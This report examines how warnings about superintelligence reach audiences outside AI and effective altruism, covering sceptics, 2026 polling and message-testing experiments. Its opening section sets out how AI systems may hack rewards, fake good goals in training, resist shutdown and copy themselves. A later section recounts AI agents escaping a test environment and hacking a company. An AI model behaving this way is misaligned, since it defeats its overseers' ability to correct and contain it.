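# Communicating about superintelligence with people outside AI and effective altruism

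## What superintelligence means and who the outside audiences are

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No one has built it yet, but the leading AI companies are trying to, and some of their researchers warn that the attempt could end in human extinction. For years this warning circulated mainly among AI researchers and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. It has since reached an outside audience of people who take ideas seriously but belong to neither group.

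The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). Those domains include planning and persuasion as well as mathematics. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker idea, a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Campaigners sometimes set the bar for superintelligence lower than Bostrom did. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, applies the term to any AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). People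 who answer two polls about "superintelligence" may therefore have quite different systems in mind.

"Existential risk" is just as ambiguous. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides of the debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. In this report, the term means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

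### The argument that it could be dangerous

Developers have spent more than a decade improving AI with more data and computing power, and AI now does part of the engineering work on its own successors. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves its own intelligence and uses each gain to make the next one. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that estimates of when this could happen have since moved earlier.

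Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour, rather than by writing goals into them. The reward is only a stand-in for what developers want, so capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Reward also shapes what a system does without determining why it does it. Similarly, an employee who works hard out of loyalty and one who works hard because the boss is watching behave differently only when the boss is away.

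People may not always be able to correct a system that has the wrong goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and has more resources, so the system has a reason to resist correction. This is called instrumental convergence, and it requires neither malice nor consciousness. Stephen Hawking compared such a system to someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without hating ants.

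At present, people notice bad behaviour in AI systems and penalise it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this safeguard fails once people can no longer notice or understand what the systems are doing, and that a clever system could fake good goals in training to gain power later. Shutting the system down may not work either if it has already copied itself across the internet or can persuade its operators to leave it running. Writers on the subject call this situation loss of control.

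*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate without help. The verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Three of the six authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, and the modest verdict is more credible because a stronger one would have helped the institute's campaign. However, the verdict is dated, since the systems studied came from mid-2025 or earlier. For example, the raters leaned against the claim that models understand their own situation. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, cite OpenAI's documentation of GPT-6 Astra,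 a 2026 model, as evidence that the newest systems can often tell when someone is testing them. They also cite investigations from August 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

### What the sceptics hold

Some sceptics think the concept of superintelligence is confused. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that runs from animals through humans up to superintelligence. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Alexander replies that the argument for danger rests on a much weaker assumption than Pinker supposes. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, and if the trend continues, some later model will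 surpass humans. This reply doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments, but that point bears more on how fast superintelligence could arrive than on whether it can. Other critics also focus on speed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists their objections to the intelligence explosion, including diminishing returns and poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth.

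The main rival view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They later had to explain, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "normal" does not mean mundane. They expect advanced AI to spread slowly and think people can keep it under control even without solving the problem of how to give it the right goals. The AI Futures Project's forecasters dispute both claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

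A recent headline reads "AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction" (Forlini, 2026). LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, explained his reasoning on the Lex Fridman podcast. He argued that capability will arrive gradually, breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and countermeasures will appear as they always have. He said a personal AI assistant would filter out manipulative AI, much like a spam filter. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, told the same host that past countermeasures are no reassurance because extinction allows no second chance.

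In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down hundreds of such arguments from that podcast. In the debate on existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists concerned causes and 26% concerned forecasts. Another 19% concerned facts about the present, about half the share the researchers would have expected from how often speakers bring them up. Only 11% concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. If this pattern holds beyond the guests of one podcast, a communicator who lists facts about current AI or appeals to the value of human life is mostly addressing points that the other side already accepts.

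Other critics object to the conversation itself. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and others call talk of extinction a distraction from present harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues checked this claim against laws and corporate behaviour and found little support for it. Attention to present harms had held steady or grown, though they allow that some trade-offs exist. The critic Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, suspects that the warnings enrich the companies that issue them. Such a motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the companies' warnings are false.

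Others accept part of the warning but reject the timetable. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) sees many real risks in AI but treats extinction by 2030 as fantasy.

### How the subject left its first communities

Effective altruists sent money and talented people into research on AI risk early, when few others would. They and their allies also kept the subject to themselves, partly on purpose. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article that argues for broader outreach, they thought a small group of capable people with access to executives and officials could do the work, while publicity might set off the race they feared. They discussed the subject in long technical blog posts and closed meetings. When a survey around 2024 asked 17 prominent AI safety specialists what their community was getting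 wrong, their main complaints included that it was insular and that its arguments were too theoretical.

Bostrom's book was the first to bring the subject to a large outside audience, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. On 11 January 2015, CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, announced in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed a letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction, only "potential pitfalls". Its signatories included LeCun, Hawking and Elon Musk.

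Eight years later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with professors of climate science, pandemics and nuclear technology. No leader from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had signed.

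Popular books and scenarios about superintelligence appeared in 2025. In October of that year, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. Over ten years, the request had grown from more research to a prohibition, and the signatories had broadened from computer scientists to public figures from many fields.

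The widest attention came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that none of this was new. Bostrom had published much the same warning twelve years earlier.

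### Four audiences and four aims

Outside audiences differ in how much time they have and in what they can check. The general public is the largest audience, and most of its members give AI little sustained thought. Engaged lay readers and listeners spend hours on a book or podcast without a professional reason to. Elites, such as legislators, officials, editors and senior scholars, have jobs that give them unusual influence over policy or public debate. A legislator may have ten minutes for the subject, and staff to look into it afterwards. Domain experts specialize in a field other than AI, such as economics or medicine, and can test the part of the argument that falls within that field. An economist, for example, will notice if a speaker doesn't know the literature on growth. The groups overlap. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics who signed the 2025 statement, is both a domain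 expert and a member of the elite.

Communicators also want different things from these people. Awareness means having heard of the warning. Understanding means being able to restate the argument, including the part about training and goals. Agreement means finding the argument convincing. Action means doing something in response, such as voting, donating or changing the law. A communicator can easily achieve one of these aims without the others, as with LeCun, who understands the argument thoroughly but disagrees with it.

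Bostrom's book shows how a warning can succeed at raising awareness but fail to slow development. It made a large audience aware of the danger, and some powerful readers agreed with it. According to Transformer, it also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, one of the two companies that Coxon would later accuse of racing towards superintelligence. Those readers took the warning seriously and responded by building the technology themselves. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether one thinks cautious people should build it first. For anyone who hoped the book would slow development, this was close to the worst result its success could have had. Daniel Filan, one of the 17 specialists in the survey, compared it to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

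### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a documentary about superintelligence changes minds. The cheapest design is a survey that asks viewers the same questions before and after the film. If support for regulation rises by five points, the film may be the cause, but so may anything else that happened in between. A survey conducted before and after Coxon's resignation, for example, would also have picked up the effect of that news. To account for other events, researchers can add a control group that answers the same questions both times without seeing the film. The film's effect is the difference between the change in the viewers' answers and the change in the control group's. Ideally, researchers assign people to the two groups at random, because otherwise the groups may differ from the start.

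In a survey experiment, researchers show a message to a random subset of participants and something unrelated to the rest, then compare their questionnaire answers, usually within minutes. This isolates the message's effect well, but participants have agreed to pay attention, and many of them would have scrolled past the message at home. A field experiment tests the message in ordinary life. For example, an organisation might send a film to a random half of its mailing list and survey the whole list a month later. Many recipients will never watch the film, so the average effect tends to be smaller but closer to what a real campaign would achieve.

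Researchers compare studies that use different scales by expressing effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, a five-point shift equals 0.2 standard deviations. So does a 0.3-point shift on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it.

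Effects also decay. If the five points have shrunk to two after a month, most of the persuasion has worn off, and measurements taken only on the first day would not show this.

The hardest problem in measuring the effect of podcasts, books and films is self-selection, because people choose whether to watch, attend or answer. Someone who finishes a three-hour interview about superintelligence was probably interested before it began, so a survey of such listeners can show high concern even if the interview changed nothing. Petitions have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute has counted 134,015 signatures under its 2025 statement, but that count leaves out everyone who saw the statement and did not sign.

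### Opinion leaders and the two-step flow

Most of these designs treat people as if they formed opinions alone. In the 1940s the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town during a presidential campaign. Few voters changed their minds, and those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers, as Lazarsfeld's student Katz (2022) recalls in *His Master's Voice*. The researchers came to suspect that certain ordinary people, whom they named opinion leaders, followed the news more closely than others and passed it on. An opinion leader is a person through whom others receive and interpret news and ideas. Their hypothesis became known as the two-step flow of communication, and *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) gives its original wording: "ideas often flow from radio and print to opinion leaders", and from them to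 less active people.

The Ohio evidence rested on what voters said about themselves, so Katz and Lazarsfeld went to Decatur, Illinois, and asked women to name the people who had influenced their choices in food, fashion, films and politics. They then tracked those people down. The results, published as *Personal Influence* in 1955, supported the hypothesis. A later study followed a new antibiotic among doctors in four Midwestern towns. The doctors whom colleagues most often named as friends prescribed it earliest. Doctors first heard about the drug from company salesmen, then traded opinions with colleagues, and then found confirmation in a journal article.

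Katz later corrected the original two-step idea. Influence probably passes through more than two steps, and people switch between leading and following. It tends to come from equals rather than superiors, so an opinion leader on AI may well be a colleague or neighbour with no public standing. Katz adds that influential people can also lead the resistance to a new idea.

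## What the public believes about superintelligence in 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might endanger humanity, but few named it among the issues that mattered most to them. The main polls date from the weeks after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when the heads of several AI companies were urging a slowdown and President Trump was calling the warnings a hoax. Most pollsters asked about "AI" in general, without specifying how capable it might become.

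### Three polls on human survival

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It found that 73% of US adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

Politico and the London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, combined these groups into the 63% who say AI "could destroy humanity one day" and left out the word "moderate".

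From 9 to 13 October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about several possible consequences of the growth of AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

Much of the difference between the headline figures on fear of extinction comes from which answers they include. Someone who read only the headlines might conclude that this fear had halved within a month.

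| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers in the headline | Headline figure | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | 38% (very concerned) |
| Politico/Public First, in Blaze Media | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | 37% (almost certain or significant) |
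| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High | 33% | 33% (high) |

The figures in the last column are close, but they measure slightly different things. Quinnipiac asked about concern, while the other two polls asked about the size of the risk. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may be very concerned about it and still call the risk low. Politico's figure also depends on which answers are counted, and would fall to 17% if only "almost certain" were included. The ABC figure may combine two answers, because UDN's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese report on the same poll, describes the risk as "high or very high". Read cautiously, the polls suggest that about a third of US adults seriously fear extinction from AI, and that another quarter to a third have a milder worry.

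A poll's other questions can also affect the answers. The ABC poll asked about extinction alongside hacking, which 73% rated a high risk, and the loss of many jobs, which 65% did. Extinction may look remote next to those. The figure falls much further when respondents have to choose among causes of extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked US adults for the single most likely cause, and 4% chose AI while 42% chose nuclear war. A month later, 61% of respondents in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) believed AI could threaten civilization.

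That 61% is close to Politico's 63% three years later, but the questions were worded too differently to show whether opinion changed. Repeated questions are a better measure of change. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). The figure was 53% in the September poll, so that month's warnings made no visible difference to this answer, though people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting their daily lives to get worse.

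### Slowing down or stopping

Americans want to slow AI down, but very few want to stop it completely, according to a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over the four days to 20 September, in which 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The rest were unsure or did not answer.

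Support for a pause depends on the other options in the poll. Politico asked people to choose between pausing development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for its significant benefits. 48% chose the pause and 31% chose continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. Many people who prefer a pause to full speed would probably choose slowing down if it were offered.

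When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the reverse. CBS didn't force the choice, and most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China. If both polls are right, many Americans want the country to develop AI both safely and faster than its rivals, and they put safety first only when they have to choose.

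A late September poll of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette did define "superintelligent AI", as a system that outdoes people in almost every area, from doing science to planning strategy and persuading others. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. People can oppose building superintelligent AI and still want ordinary AI to continue, so this result doesn't contradict the CBS one.

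### Worry and priority in the midterms

Few voters treat AI as a top issue, even among those who think it is likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but just 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all respondents, did not name AI.

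The later warnings, in September, didn't put AI at the top of the agenda for the midterm elections on 3 November. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll, where voters picked their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Among people who voted Republican, immigration was second.

AI did enter the election through data centres, the large computing facilities that run it. They were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, cites the NBC News exit poll, in which 23% called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. That is a lot for a subject with almost no electoral history, but roughly nine in ten voters in the CBS poll called government corruption a major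 factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

These votes are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who opposed a local data centre mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. But CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centres.

Distrust of both parties may partly explain why so many people worry about AI but so few vote on it. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. A voter who fears extinction but sees no party likely to prevent it has little reason to make AI a top issue. None of these polls tested that explanation, and voters may simply find grocery bills more urgent.

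### Differences by party, age and sex

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but how much more depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Politico poll, about 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, and 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS found that views didn't closely follow party, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it.

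The October gap is wider than the September ones. That could mean Republicans moved towards Trump's position in between, or only that the ABC poll's question was stricter.

Views on policy differ more by party. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were nearly even, at 44% to 40%. In the ABC poll, 80% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

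Young adults dislike AI more than older adults do. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In an NBC News poll from around the start of March, reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), AI's net rating (positive minus negative views) was minus 44 among voters aged 18 to 34, minus 41 among women under 50 and plus 2 among men over 50. A Pew survey covered in The Washington Stand's *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026) found a smaller difference between the sexes, with 68% of women and 58% of men saying that AI is moving too fast. All of these questions concern AI in general, so young adults' dislike of it may reflect worries about finding a first job rather than about extinction.

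### Other countries

People outside the United States share the fear. Politico and Public First also polled adults in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany in September. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half of adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In Canada, the UK and France, the share was close to the American two-thirds. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK. In Canada and the UK, 53% would accept falling behind other countries for safety. Views in Europe and Canada were mostly similar across parties.

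Attitudes elsewhere are more mixed. The polling company Ipsos surveys 32 countries every year. The Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide. Increasingly, the same people feel both. Attitudes shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released, and have changed little since.

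### Trust in AI companies

Americans have little confidence in the companies that build AI. Quinnipiac found that 24% had some or a lot of trust in these companies' leaders, while 74% had not much or none. A Bentley University and Gallup poll asked about businesses in general, and 27% of adults trusted them to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Trust was lowest in a survey by Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company, which questioned nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts.

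People can distrust a company and still believe its warnings. In the US part of the Politico poll, about half of adults thought people at AI companies sincerely believed AI could destroy humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, as Marx and other critics suspect. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing.

### What insiders expect and the public does not

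In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and a sample of US adults the same questions, and published the results on 16 October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Anthropic's employees see unreleased systems, which may make them better informed. They have also chosen to work at a company built on the expectation of rapid progress, so the comparison doesn't establish who is right.

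Polling suggests that lack of awareness is no longer the main reason warnings about superintelligence have little effect. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. But many people who are already worried don't expect AI to become much more capable within a few years, and a danger that seems decades away can easily matter less to them than the price of petrol.

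The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI causing harm autonomously. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS found the same order. AI researchers' argument about training and goals, set out in the first section, concerns the second danger. Someone can be very concerned about human survival, and count towards the 73%, without having heard that argument. The polls are only indirect evidence of what people understand, because the pollsters didn't ask anyone to explain how superintelligence might escape control.

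Better understanding of AI may not make people more worried. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, sees the six-country results as a classic technology panic. He notes that a third or more of people in every country except Spain had rarely or never used AI, and he expects fear to fade with experience. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), however, adults who knew more about current AI were more likely to support stronger regulation and to recognise the risks of advanced systems. The institute campaigns for such regulation, and people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

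*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 400 registered US voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences rated 18 risks from AI. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. The voters rated them as more likely than the specialists did, and more of the voters wanted to slow development. Only 120 of the 8,000 specialists emailed took part, and their answers predate the systems of 2026. Still, the specialists in that study were less worried than the voters, whereas at Anthropic many of the people closest to the technology expect far more of it than the public does.

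## Which arguments and examples change people's minds

Researchers test what changes people's minds about AI, which polls don't measure, by showing them arguments, headlines or stories and comparing their reactions. A few minutes of reading can make people more worried, though often only slightly, and concrete examples probably work better than abstract arguments. Almost all of these studies measured opinions straight after the reading, so we know little about how long the changes last.

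### Real arguments and a sham one

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or take away much of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate. Estimates rose by 1.3 percentage points on average. Of the participants, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it.

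One of the eleven arguments was a sham. It was introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked ninth at raising their estimates. People's opinion of a message is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, which is a problem for studies that only ask which message people like best.

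In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The average rose only in rounds without counterarguments. The sample is tiny, but the reversal is a reason to distrust tests of one-sided messages, because outside a survey most people hear counterarguments too.

The argument that experts put a substantial chance, for example 5%, on human extinction came last. A reader of the post suggested that the 5% figure may have pulled estimates down, since the average participant had started at 24%. If so, the poor result was due to the low figure rather than the appeal to expert opinion.

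Estimates rose most after arguments about human activity getting out of control, for example through catastrophic tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents ranked lower. With only about 45 readers per argument, chance could easily have produced this order. However, the order matches the much larger Quinnipiac poll, in which more people feared humans using AI to do harm than AI doing harm on its own.

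### Why people reject the extinction warning

In one survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26% disagreed. Researchers then showed the statement to a new sample, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of those who disagreed.

The most common reason for scepticism, given by 36% of sceptics, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Far fewer said that people would always control AI (9%) or that the fears were science fiction (3%). Only two people objected that AI has no physical body. Advocates often answer that objection, so some of their effort may go into points that few sceptics raise.

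The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% against 28%). The statement may have prompted it by leading people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many also brought up climate change. Someone who disagrees for this reason may still want AI regulated. The researchers also warn that people can be wrong about why they believe something, so answering a stated objection may not change the belief.

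Those who said "not yet" mostly treated it as a complete answer, as if a danger that doesn't exist yet needs no attention. The argument for acting early also depends on the claim that people may be unable to correct a superintelligent system once it exists. A headline or one-sentence statement leaves that claim out.

### Jobs and children against extinction

If people think other problems matter more, a campaign could start from those problems. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the communications agency Blue State, and want to mobilise the public to demand rules that reduce AI risk.

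One study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

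This method ranks messages, but it can't show whether any of them works. A message about extinction might persuade many people to sign a petition and still rank below a message about jobs in every comparison. The sham argument about music is another reason for caution, because this study also asked people to judge messages rather than measuring how the messages affected them. With three messages per theme, one bad message can greatly lower the average. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the score of the whole mental health theme.

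The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness as a political message. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Extinction also came last in a larger British trial, but environmental harms ranked above job losses. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, describes the trial, which the Social Change Lab ran in March with 3,467 adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. The index probably measures the harms relative to each other, and its scores are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants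 went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign.

The post finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But the comparison doesn't show that the extinction message explains the smaller number, because joining a march takes far more effort than signing a petition, and the petitioners had a specific local project they could realistically block.

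### A real incident

People who say AI is "not a threat yet" might change their minds if they saw an early case of the threat. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to rate a message as they listened. The message began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

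In the July round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, the full extent of a new incident became known. AI agents from OpenAI had escaped their restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed real.

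However, the script also changed in other ways. The new version acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also stopped relying on three executives who had failed to convince conservatives, which might have helped regardless of what replaced them. No control group heard the new script without the incident. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" but gives no scores in its summary.

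The result is still plausible, because the incident is direct evidence against the "not yet" objection and resembles loss of control much more closely than unemployment does. But a sceptic can accept the story and still reject the larger claim, because an AI system that escapes a test environment and hacks a company is very far from one that could defeat humanity.

Engagious also found that participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals in the script included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaign for measures like these may not need to convince people that extinction is possible. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general.

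Participants also heard an opposing script with promises that AI would transform health, food production and the economy. Engagious itself calls the script's arguments weak, and participants disbelieved many of them. Stronger opposing arguments would have made the test harder, given the effect of counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey.

### Wording, stories and personal scenarios

Critics of AI hype often object to language that attributes human qualities to AI, because they think it misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes opinions by surveying 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. One version said that nobody fully understands how large AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while another said that nobody understands the mechanisms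 behind them. The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers pooled the results for texts about chatbots and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data fitted a change in their view of AI's effect about 147,000 times better than no change. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was 37.

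The packet left readers gloomier about AI, but the results were inconclusive on whether it convinced them that humans might lose control of AI, the danger that most concerns AI safety researchers. That is a poor result for a communicator who wants people to understand the argument rather than just dislike AI.

The Doomsday results compare the same people's answers before and after they read the packet, without a control group. Outside news is unlikely to explain a change within a session of about 40 minutes, but participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions before and after about safety testing and loss of control, which may have produced or hidden some changes in people's views. The result on AI's effect on society is the most reliable because they asked that question in the same words both times.

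Stories can raise concern too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, and the researchers attribute the differences in effect to how vivid readers found each story.

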